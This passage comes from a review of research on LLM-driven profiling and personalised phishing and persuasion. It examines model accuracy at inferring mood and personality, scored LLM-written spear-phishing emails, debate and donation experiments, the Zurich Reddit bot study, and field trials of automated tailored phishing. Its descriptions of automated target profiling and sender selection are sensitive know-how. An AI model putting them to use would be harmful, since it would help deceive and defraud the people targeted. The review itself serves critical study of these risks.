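- **Sarcasm** can reverse the meaning of the words. The most detailed instructions that Bombino and colleagues gave their models listed "Nice job genius" as a possible attack, but the models did better at finding attacks with the shortest instructions.
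- **Dialect and slang** change what a word conveys. In Boston, for example, "wicked" often just means "very", but a word-counting tool might score it as negative. Davoudi and colleagues note that slang and memes also change quickly, so a model trained on older posts can fall behind.
- **Language** limits how far the results apply. The SemEval texts and the comments about praise and attacks were in English, and a model may be less accurate in a language with less training text.
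- **Performance for an audience** separates what people post from what they feel. Bombino and colleagues took some of their attacks from a Reddit forum called "roastme", where people post pictures of themselves and invite strangers to insult them. A model that labels such a comment as an attack is right about the words, but it would be wrong to conclude that the two people are enemies.

None of the accuracy figures above is broken down by these causes, so they don't show how many errors each one accounts for.

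Someone's mood may change before a correct reading of it can be used. Gilbert and Karahalios's participant with the former neighbour was furious with her on the day of the study, but still rated the friendship 0.8. A model analysing an angry post from that afternoon would have identified the mood correctly but misjudged the relationship. Distinguishing a passing mood from a lasting attitude takes posts from different times. One complaint about an employer after a bad shift reflects a mood, while similar complaints every few weeks for a year suggest an attitude.

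The SemEval data can't show how well models make this distinction. The 0.667 score combines two abilities, telling cheerful people from gloomy ones and telling one person's good days from their bad days. In the training data, 92% of the writers took part in only one two-week period, which is too short to reveal much about a lasting attitude.

The competition also asked teams to predict how a writer's mood would change by the next entry. Text was of little use for this. Hryhoryeva and colleagues' best system used only the writer's recent ratings and what it had learned about that writer, and its correlations were 0.675 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. A simple formula using just the latest rating got 0.615 and 0.670, and adding the text lowered these to 0.430 and 0.405. The formula works partly because someone at the bottom of the scale can only go up. An attacker may therefore be able to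 infer from a post how someone felt when they wrote it, but not how they will feel when a message arrives.

### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers test a model's estimates by comparing them with people's scores on a questionnaire.

Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate the five traits from Facebook status updates, without training either model for the task. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the estimates' correlations with questionnaire scores were between 0.29 and 0.33. Openness and extraversion were the easiest traits to estimate. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the estimates were about as good as those from older methods, but their accuracy differed between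 demographic groups. Piastra and Catellani found similar correlations, roughly 0.25 to 0.40, when they used GPT-4 on written text.

A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation between people (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Suppose scores on an extraversion questionnaire have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 95% of people score between 30 and 70. If a model's estimate from someone's posts is one standard deviation above its average estimate, the best prediction of that person's actual score is 50 + 0.33 × 10, or about 53. The standard deviation around that prediction is 10 × √(1 − 0.33²), or about 9.4. The 95% range is therefore 35 to 72, which is slightly higher than the original range and only a little narrower.

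If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the correlation, r, also determines how often a model would correctly classify someone as above or below average. That proportion is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The mood figures in the table are approximate because the competition's correlations combine differences between people with changes in the same person.

| What the model estimated | Correlation with people's own answers | Variation explained | Right about above or below average |
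|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, from Facebook posts | 0.29 to 0.33 | 8% to 11% | 59% to 61% |
| Personality, from other written text | 0.25 to 0.40 | 6% to 16% | 58% to 63% |
| Arousal, from answers about feelings | 0.55 | 31% | 69% |
| Valence, from answers about feelings | 0.67 | 44% | 73% |

Questionnaires are imperfect too, partly because people like to present themselves well, so these correlations may understate how much the models detected. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its results were close to those of quite different methods, which suggests that the limit on accuracy may be how much of someone's personality shows in their posts.

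Lermen and colleagues' system for linking accounts became much more accurate when it gave only high-confidence answers. It seems that an attacker could not improve personality estimates in the same way, because Piastra and Catellani found that the stated confidence of the model they tested was a poor guide to whether its estimates were right.

### Which inferences an attacker could use

Relationships are more useful to an attacker than mood or personality, and the attacker may not need to know how close they are. For *Social Phishing*, Indiana University researchers collected only who was connected to whom before sending messages that appeared to come from friends. Estimates of tie strength could help an attacker choose which contact to impersonate, although that experiment didn't test whether a closer friend's name works better. Mistaking the type of relationship is riskier than misjudging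 its closeness, since a message that treats a colleague as a sister would probably make the recipient suspicious.

Mood is useful to an attacker mainly when someone has stated it. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues list emotional exploitation as one of seven attack strategies, with examples including grief, stress, birthdays and promotions. People tend to announce most of these, so an attacker can use the event without estimating a mood. A mood that a model infers from the tone of a few posts is much less certain, and it may have passed by the time the message arrives.

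Personality estimates are too noisy to rely on for an individual. Suppose a message matched to someone's extraversion became more persuasive, and a mismatched one became less persuasive by the same amount. With a model that is right 61% of the time, the average gain would be only 22% of the full effect (61% − 39%). This could still be worthwhile across thousands of messages if the full effect were large and the matching cost almost nothing.

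None of the mood and personality studies above tested whether using these inferences makes an attack succeed. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues generated emails based on sentiment but did not send them to the people concerned.

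## Studies of how people judge and respond to tailored text

Testing a deceptive email on the person it describes is ethically difficult, so many researchers use indirect tests. Some ask readers to rate emails or predict how they would respond. Others give a model personal data about someone and test whether its arguments or charity appeals become more persuasive.

### Scoring 17,916 emails

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had five models write 17,916 emails to the owners of the 200 Instagram accounts they had sampled. Each email combined one of seven strategies, such as posing as someone the target trusts, with a kind of personal cue from the posts. Three models, none of which had written the email, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about it, and the majority answer counted. The questions were whether the email fitted the posts, was persuasive, played on emotions, contained personal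 details, read naturally, made a clear request, had a credible sender, and was technically polished (for example, with a realistic web address).

Two people checked the judges' answers on 150 emails and agreed with 1,173 of 1,200 (97.75%). Most of the answers were yes, which makes the high agreement less impressive. If the 150 emails were typical, a judge that always answered yes would have been right about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about the sender's credibility.

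For comparison, the researchers took 6,000 real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), which runs a widely used exchange for phishing reports. Models classed 3,937 of these as spear phishing and scored them on seven of the eight qualities. They couldn't score the eighth, fit with the recipient's posts, because the recipients were unknown.

| Quality | Model-written emails (range across five models) | Reported phishing | Gap in percentage points |
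|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 75% to 92% | 8.6% | 67 to 84 |
| Persuasiveness | 78% to 99.7% | 32.7% | 46 to 67 |
| Sender credibility | 57% to 88% | 15.4% | 42 to 72 |
| Natural language | about 100% | 51.0% | 49 |
| Emotional manipulation | 74% to 99% | 54.4% | 19 to 45 |
| Technical polish | 98% to 99.8% | 78.1% | 20 to 22 |
| Clear request | 79% to 94% | 64.4% | 15 to 30 |

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mainly from the social-media material and less from the models' fluency, but their figures don't really support this. For two of the five models, the gap in natural language is wider than the gap in sender credibility, and a fluent email may seem more persuasive whatever it is about. The study could not separate the two causes because it had no comparison group of emails that the same models wrote without seeing any posts.

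It is also strange that the models found personal details in only 8.6% of the emails they classed as spear phishing, since an email was supposed to qualify only if it was targeted, personalised and manipulative. The scoring guide called for several personal details, so it was probably stricter than the first test. Either way, most of the 3,937 emails seem closer to generic phishing than to the patient, researched approaches of a group like Star Blizzard. The most convincing emails may also be missing, because the sample includes only those that someone recognised and reported.

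The model-written emails also had an advantage because a model could decline to write when the posts offered too little to work with, which removed some of the weakest attempts. Gemini wrote 1,423 emails for the 200 people, while Gemma wrote 5,045. An email could also score well for personalisation and still puzzle the person who received it, because a typical one contained only one or two real details among many invented ones.

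### What 70 readers thought of the emails

The same researchers recruited 70 adults in the US through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person read three phishing emails and two harmless ones. The models wrote the phishing emails for one group, and the other group's came from the APWG reports. There were 35 phishing emails of each kind, and three people rated each one.

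On a scale from 1 to 5, the average suspicion was 2.75 for the model-written phishing emails and 4.44 for the reported phishing. The harmless emails scored 3.11 in the first group and 2.83 in the second, so people found the models' phishing slightly less suspicious than harmless emails.

The genuine mail was a poor baseline for that last comparison. It came from the archive of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. A stranger reading someone else's office email from that period has little idea what it refers to, so a score near the middle of the scale may mean that the reader couldn't tell. The difference between 2.75 and 4.44 is more reliable, but as in the larger comparison, the two sets of emails differ in their writing as well as in their personal details.

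The researchers removed links and personal identifiers from the screenshots they showed participants. This protected everyone involved, but it also removed one of the best clues that an email is fake and some of the personalisation the study was about. The participants weren't the emails' targets, so they couldn't know which details were true, and they had no password or money at risk.

The study provides some evidence that personal details mattered. Among the 35 model-written emails, those that readers rated as more personalised tended to be rated less suspicious (correlation −0.49). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. But the same people gave both ratings, so a good overall impression of an email could have affected both. The strategies also differed, and the most suspicious emails were mostly threats, romantic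 approaches and offers of a reward, which often come from strangers anyway.

### Asking targets about emails written for them

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, avoided the biggest of these problems by showing people emails addressed to themselves. The 60 participants were 33 academic researchers and 27 people who worked outside universities. Each provided a work email address, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write seven emails to that person. Before writing five of the seven, the model could search the web for information about the participant.

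Kim and colleagues did not send their phishing emails but showed them to people in an online survey and asked what they would probably do. For one of the seven types of email, 28 of the 60 people (46.67%) said that they would click the link. Summaries of the study often quote this figure as a click rate, but they differ on what it means. In their 2024 preprint, Kim and colleagues wrote that the click rate "reached up to 46.67%", while in the abstract of the conference version they wrote that the agents "boosted click rate" by that amount. The figure is the share of people who said that they would click, not a rate of real clicks or an increase.

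The comparison relevant to personalisation, between emails written with and without web search, gave much smaller numbers. With search, 16 people (26.7%) said they would click the link in Claude's general-purpose email, compared with 13 (21.7%) without it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12 (20%) and 6 (10%). Chance could account for much of these differences of three and six people. Even without search, the models had each person's work address, which can reveal a name and an employer, so the comparison is between more and less personal detail.

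Changing the sender made a bigger difference. Claude with web search also wrote the email with the 46.67% result, but the researchers had told the model to use a sender from a different institution from the target's. That raised the number of people who said they would click from 16 to 28. Kim and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to recognise a false address from an unfamiliar organisation. Participants also named the sender as the factor that most affected whether they thought an email was phishing (62.3%), ahead of details about their own expertise (31.6%).

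The emails fitted better when the web contained more information about the target. For any given type of email, at most 12.1% of the academics said that none of the information was accurate, compared with as many as 40.7% of the other participants, even for emails written with web search. University websites often list people's projects and publications, so results for academics probably overstate what an attacker could find about most people. The study used general web search and doesn't show how much of the material came from social media.

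About 13% of participants said they would click on emails written with web search even though they were unsure that the email was genuine or thought it was phishing. For emails written without search, the figures were 10% for Claude and 3% for GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues think that the personal details caught people's interest. If so, a relevant email might get a click from someone who doesn't trust it. Studies that ask only whether an email looks real would miss this, so readers should be cautious about their results.

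Stated intentions are also imperfect evidence. The participants had agreed to let a model search for them and write to them, so they knew roughly what they were looking at. Some may have been warier than usual, while others may have ticked "click link" because doing so had no consequences. The survey also included no genuine emails, so it can't show how many people would have said the same about a real invitation.

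### Persuasion with and without personal data

Persuasion experiments can isolate the effect of personal data more cleanly, because researchers can give the same model information about some people and withhold it for others. Few such experiments have been done. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tailored the model's messages to individuals. Outside that review, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small experiments, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages that ChatGPT matched to a person's psychological profile had more influence than unmatched ones.

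The best-known experiment is reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people took part in 600 short online debates about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents of each kind received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation of the person they were debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

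The odds that someone would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without the data. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) When these two opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the data, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans. Humans with the data didn't do better either.

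The 81.2% figure comes from comparing a model that had personal data with a human who didn't, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of the model. It doesn't prove that personalisation works, though many readers took it that way. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, and the original paper got the statistics for that comparison wrong. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues (2026) reported in an *Author Correction* that the difference was not statistically significant. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. This means that when the two versions differed in persuasiveness, the one with personal data would be more persuasive about 60% of the time, with a range from 49% to 69%. With only 150 debates in each of these groups, the experiment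 could easily have missed a real effect, but it can't establish that there is one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tested three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and explanation of it. In the other two, they used such explanations and nine facts, such as age and party, as training data, either to adjust the model or to build a second model that picked the most promising reply.

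On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. With a simple instruction to be persuasive, the models moved opinions by 8.34 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points, roughly five times as much as personalisation. The effect of personal data therefore seems to be real but small. Poor data probably doesn't explain this, since someone's own explanation of their view is better material for a debate than anything a model could infer from their photographs. However, the models could also learn about people during the conversations, which averaged seven turns. They couldn't do this in a single email, so personal data could matter more there.

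### When people have money to give away

Donating is closer to what an attacker wants than giving an opinion, because people have to act at their own expense. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed people six short social-media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal aimed at a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

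In the first experiment, with 658 people, the well-matched posts raised more than the mismatched ones but no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the average well-matched post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a mismatched one. Accurate tailoring raised donations by about a quarter in the second experiment, but the increase was less than a third of a cent, and people may behave differently when they have more to lose.

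The study also tested how well participants' ratings of each post's persuasiveness predicted donations. The rank correlation was 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Squaring these gives about 12% and 14%, which leaves most of the differences in donations unexplained. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's well-matched and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though well-matched posts as a whole brought in more money. They rated its mismatched posts lower, at 4.55, so they did notice bad tailoring.

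*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar gap in other experiments on charitable giving. Changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated.

### The withdrawn Reddit experiment

The personal data in the three largest of these persuasion experiments came from surveys. A team from the University of Zurich instead took it from people's online profiles without asking them. Its bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The team measured success by counting "deltas", symbols that users award to comments that change their minds. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on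 Reddit* describes a separate bot that scanned users' profiles for personal details to use in the comments. Some of the bots also posed as invented people, including a male rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's users had no chance to consent to the experiment or refuse it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university later said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had carried out the research, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

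What the team did was wrong, even though asking for consent at the start of each conversation would have given away the disguise. People on the forum had agreed to argue with strangers, but not to have a bot search their old posts for useful facts, and a rape survivor could have confided in an account that falsely claimed to belong to one. Because the results are unpublished, the experiment also doesn't help show whether details from posting histories make a message more persuasive.

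### Why neither measure shows that an attack would succeed

People who rate an email have to examine it, while phishing victims, like the NIST staff who clicked, often see no reason to. A survey can therefore show how convincing an email is when examined, and which details people look at, but not how many people would examine it during normal work. This could make ratings understate an attacker's chances. Removing links from the emails, or showing the emails to people who can't recognise false details, has the opposite effect.

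Opinion change is further removed from phishing, because persuading someone doesn't require deceiving them about who is talking. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, about three in four of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI tended to move further towards its view, although the researchers warn that this is only a correlation. But a phishing email usually fails once the recipient works out that the sender is fake. It also doesn't need to change the recipient's opinions, since someone who pays a false invoice already accepts that invoices should be paid.

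In a debate, personal details help a model choose an argument, whereas in phishing they can help an attacker choose a believable sender and a reason for writing. The 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured are good evidence against the idea that a few personal facts let a model persuade anyone of anything, but weak evidence about whether an employee would open a message that names the right supplier.

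An attack must also pass through several steps that none of these studies included. The email must reach the inbox, and the recipient must open it, click, and hand over something useful. A filter could block every email that participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would click.

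## Experiments that sent tailored messages to people

A few research teams have sent people tailored phishing messages and recorded how they responded. These field experiments come closest to measuring whether an attack would succeed, but they are hard to run because researchers have to deceive people who often haven't agreed to take part. In most of the experiments, researchers counted clicks, but in one they counted the people who gave up a password. Click rates also depend on whether they are calculated from all messages sent or only those delivered.

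### A message from a friend

Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent a harmless phishing message to students at Indiana University in April 2005 and published the results in 2007 as *Social Phishing*. They used simple scripts to copy friend lists from social networking sites, which quickly gave them a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They then matched the names against the university's address book. Each target received an email that seemed to come from a friend and linked to a site that asked for the student's university username and password. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address.

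Of the 487 students who got a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who got one from the stranger. The university's own login system checked the passwords, so the researchers never had to store them. The fake site's address clearly didn't belong to the university. The site told everyone who logged in that the server was overloaded and to try again later, and a few students came back and entered their details more than 80 times.

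This experiment used personal data only to choose the sender. Both groups received the same text, which contained nothing about the recipient's interests, mood or recent life. The 4.5-fold difference is therefore strong evidence that a trusted sender's name makes phishing more effective, but the experiment did not test tailored wording.

A third group shows that a familiar name can make up for a confusing message. These students were supposed to receive a message that a friend had forwarded from a group of friends, but a coding error made the email seem to come from the recipients themselves and greet them by someone else's name. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords, about three times the rate for a sensible message from a stranger. The researchers don't treat this as a result of the planned experiment.

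The 72% is probably higher than an attacker could expect from most people today. The targets were all aged 18 to 24, the researchers chose them partly for how much they had disclosed about themselves, and forging a friend's address was easier in 2005. An email from a stranger can also succeed without any personal data if the recipient has good reason to open it. *Social Phishing* cites an earlier exercise at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from a fictitious colonel. That figure counts clicks rather than submitted passwords, so it isn't directly comparable with the 72%.

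The students had not consented in advance, because an ethics committee had waived that requirement. The researchers told everyone afterwards, including the 810 people whose names they had used as senders. Thirty people complained. A blog that the researchers set up for discussion drew hundreds of comments, but no commenter admitted to having been fooled. Surveys that ask people whether they have fallen for phishing probably miss many cases because people are reluctant to admit it.

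### Four kinds of email to 101 volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, compared automated emails with the work of human experts. The experiment used models from 2024 and first appeared in a December 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

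The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. They knew they would receive emails, which the researchers described as targeted marketing. For two of the four groups, an agent built on GPT-4o searched social media, personal websites and workplace pages for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on the resulting profile. In one of these groups, the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending.

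The article gives the count only for the expert group. The other counts below follow from its percentages.

| Group | Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted spam about a paid workshop | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | One email about a research project, sent to the whole group | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Automated | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
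| Automated with human help | The same, with corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. For the automated emails, the share who clicked is p = 14/26, or about 0.54, and the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 26, this is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/26), or about 0.19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. (The table uses the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small groups and gives nearly the same range.)

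The other three kinds of email clearly did better than the control group's spam, whose interval lies entirely below theirs. But the experiment can't establish that automated emails are as good as an expert's. The difference between those two groups was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 28 percentage points in the expert's favour to 27 points in the model's.

The expert group received an email that Heiding and colleagues call semi-personalised. It included the recipient's name but otherwise relied on little more than everyone in the group studying or working at a university. It seemed to come from a respected researcher and invited recipients to join a research project that spanned several disciplines, so nearly anyone could find it relevant. The automated emails could mention someone's own projects and interests, yet they drew no more clicks. In this group, at least, a good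 premise that suited everyone seems to have worked about as well as a separate premise for each person.

A mistake in 11 of the 24 expert emails complicates the comparison, because the link extended past the intended words to cover the rest of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the email as planned. In groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. But if the mistake did attract clicks, perhaps because the link was so large, the expert emails' 54% click rate is too high a benchmark and deep personalisation looks better than in the headline result.

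Heiding and colleagues also point out that a single email could suit the whole group only because its members were so alike, and would probably fail with a more mixed audience. Software may therefore be most useful to an attacker when no single email would suit every target.

The gap between 12% and 54% doesn't measure the effect of personal details, although people often cite it that way. The control email was spam that asked for payment, and the researchers had toned it down until ordinary email programs would accept it. The expert email also reached 54%, with hardly any personal information. There is some evidence that personal details helped. About 40% of the survey answers from the two automated groups gave personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group, though people don't always know why they clicked.

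The agent produced accurate and useful profiles in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little information, and in 4% it found the wrong person. An attacker would probably do worse, because these volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field, which made even people with common names easy to identify.

### A trial on 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Earlier studies had tested model-written phishing on even more people, 36,699 in one case, but they sent everyone the same template.

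The researchers began with the email addresses of 7,741 employees. A web search found public information linked to 4,010 of them and nothing for the other 3,731. This split determined who could receive which email:

- People without public information couldn't receive a tailored email. The researchers randomly sent half of them a generic email written by a person and the other half a generic email written by GPT-4o.
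- From the people with public information, they randomly chose 100 to receive tailored emails written by hand.
- They divided the remaining 3,910 into three groups of similar size, according to the length of the profile that a model had written about each person.
- Within each of these three groups, they randomly chose 200 people to receive a generic email, half of them the hand-written one and half the model-written one. Everyone else, 3,310 people in total, received an automated tailored email.

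The automated system used up to five web pages per person. Small models running on the researchers' own computer extracted the relevant facts, wrote the profile, chose the best match from a list of invented senders and wrote the email. Most of these emails resembled typical university mail, such as invitations to conferences, seminars and collaborations. The hand-written generic email was a fake password reset, and GPT-4o's was an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.

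| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored, hand-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, model-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, hand-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues say they calculate their percentages from delivered emails. This is true of their 3.7%, 4.1% and 24.2% figures, but their 10.0% for automated tailored emails is a share of emails sent. As a share of delivered emails it would be 10.4%, so the reported figure slightly understates how effective tailoring was.

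The ratio of the tailored to the generic click rate is more important. The abstract says that automated tailoring "almost triples" the click rate, and the paper puts the increase at 2.74 times. But that figure matches a comparison of all tailored emails, including the hand-written ones (354 clicks on 3,276 delivered), with all generic emails (144 clicks on 3,653). Without the hand-written ones, the ratio is 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, says "three times" in one place and 2.4 times in another. Dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% click rate for hand-written generic emails gives the second figure.

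### Comparing people who have public information

All of these ratios compare different kinds of people. Everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none. People without public information seem to click less on any email. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails, while people with public information clicked on 5.9% of the same two emails.

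Some of the accounts without public information may have been unused. About 17% of the emails to those addresses bounced, compared with 4% of the automated tailored emails, and others may have reached mailboxes that nobody reads. Whatever the reason, the groups differed before any emails were tailored, so the headline ratio includes a difference that tailoring didn't cause.

The 600 people with public information who were sent generic emails provide a fairer comparison. The paper shows their click rates in a chart and gives the counts in an appendix, but doesn't calculate a ratio from them. All rates in the table below are shares of delivered emails. The second-to-last column divides the tailored rate by the rate for model-written generic emails, and the last column divides it by the combined rate for both generic emails.

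| Profile length | Tailored, automated | Generic, model-written | Generic, hand-written | Ratio to model-written | Ratio to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 1.5 | 1.8 |

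Among comparable people, automated tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, not 2.6 or 3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, so the increase was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Compared with the model-written generic email, the ratio is only 1.5, with an interval from just under 1 to 2.4. This could be the more relevant comparison, because an attacker with no personal information would presumably send the better of the two generic emails. Staff had already seen emails much like the password reset in the university's earlier phishing exercises. With only 18 clicks in the comparison group, though, this result is compatible with tailoring having no effect.

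The ratios for single rows are even less reliable, because each generic group had fewer than 100 people and between three and seven clicks. If two more people with short profiles had clicked on the model-written generic email, the first ratio in the table would have been 1.3 instead of 1.7.

Even the fairer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal facts, because the tailored and generic emails also differed in subject, sender and the model used to write them. Nobody seems to have run a large experiment comparing two versions of a message that differ only in a personal detail.

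### Why the hand-written emails did better

The result for the 100 hand-written tailored emails is clearer. A senior researcher with phishing experience spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing each email, using the same kind of web information and the same invented senders as the automated system. Recipients clicked on 24 of the 99 delivered emails. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 34%, and even its lower end is well above the automated system's 10.4%.

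The recipients were a random sample of the people with public information, so this difference can't come from comparing different kinds of people. It suggests that choosing the right fact and using it well matters more than having facts at all. Replacing generic emails with automated tailored ones multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, and replacing the automated emails with ones written by a person multiplied it by a further 2.3. However, one person wrote all 100 of those emails, and another writer might have done better or worse.

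People also outperformed the model in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment with 112 participants by some of the researchers on Heiding's team. According to Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44% in that study, while emails that people wrote with psychological techniques reached up to 79%. Human and model emails tied in Heiding and colleagues' experiment about a year later, mostly because the human rate fell by 25 points, while the models' rate rose by only 10. The change may reflect the particular emails and volunteers more than any progress by the models.

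The models in the Braunschweig experiment scored lower than a human writer, but they were also much smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result does not show that the best models of late 2026 would score lower too.

### Why people with the longest profiles clicked least

People with long profiles clicked on 6.3% of their tailored emails, about half the rate for everyone else (12.4%). Each group had more than 1,000 people, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a longer profile gives a model more information for tailoring an email.

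Czybik and colleagues think that the models used rich material badly. When a model had only a few facts, it repeated them, and the email stayed close to what was known about the person. When it had many, it paraphrased and drifted away from the details that would have made the email convincing. The researchers support this with three measurements of how far the wording carried over from one stage to the next:

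- The similarity between the source text and the profile fell from 0.4 for short profiles to 0.28 for medium and 0.2 for long ones (at the 60th percentile of each group).
- The typical email repeated 18% of the words in a short or medium profile and 17% of those in a long one.
- The share of emails that had almost none of their most frequent words in common with the profile was 65% for short profiles, 62% for medium and 70% for long.

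This explanation may be right, but the three measurements support it only weakly. The first fell most between short and medium profiles, where the click rate hardly changed. The other two barely changed, although the click rate halved. 17% of a long profile is probably more words than 18% of a short one, so emails based on long profiles may well have used more profile text. None of the three measures whether the details were true or well chosen.

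Errors in the profiles are another possibility. The researchers grouped people by the length of the profile the model wrote, which isn't quite the same as how much correct information it contained. They noticed that some profiles combined details about people with similar names, which could make a profile longer and less accurate. In a survey about workplace emails, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) found that incorrect, vague or inappropriate details raised suspicion, while details that fitted the person's role made a message more credible.

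Another possible explanation is seniority. People with long profiles are probably more often professors and other senior staff, who may be warier or have less time for email. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study inside a large organisation, found that age and the way people used computers in their jobs were both related to how often they fell for phishing. Czybik and colleagues had no such information about their participants.

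If people with long profiles were simply warier, they should also have clicked less on generic emails. They clicked on 10 of 183 (5.5%), barely less than the other two groups, who clicked on 22 of 364 (6.0%). But there were too few clicks to rule out a drop as large as the one for tailored emails.

The kind of email could also matter. Well-known academics receive many invitations to conferences and collaborations, both real and bogus, and may have learned to ignore them. This would lower their click rate for the tailored emails, which were mostly such invitations, but not for a password reset. This explanation fits the data at least as well as the researchers' own, although nobody has tested it. An experiment could take people with long profiles and give the model only three or four verified facts about a random half of them. If that half clicked more, the problem would be how the model uses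 the information it is given.

Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that publishing more about oneself is safe. It shows only that the small models tested gained nothing from long profiles. A better model, or a person who picks out the one useful detail, might gain a lot from them.

### What pushed the click rates up or down

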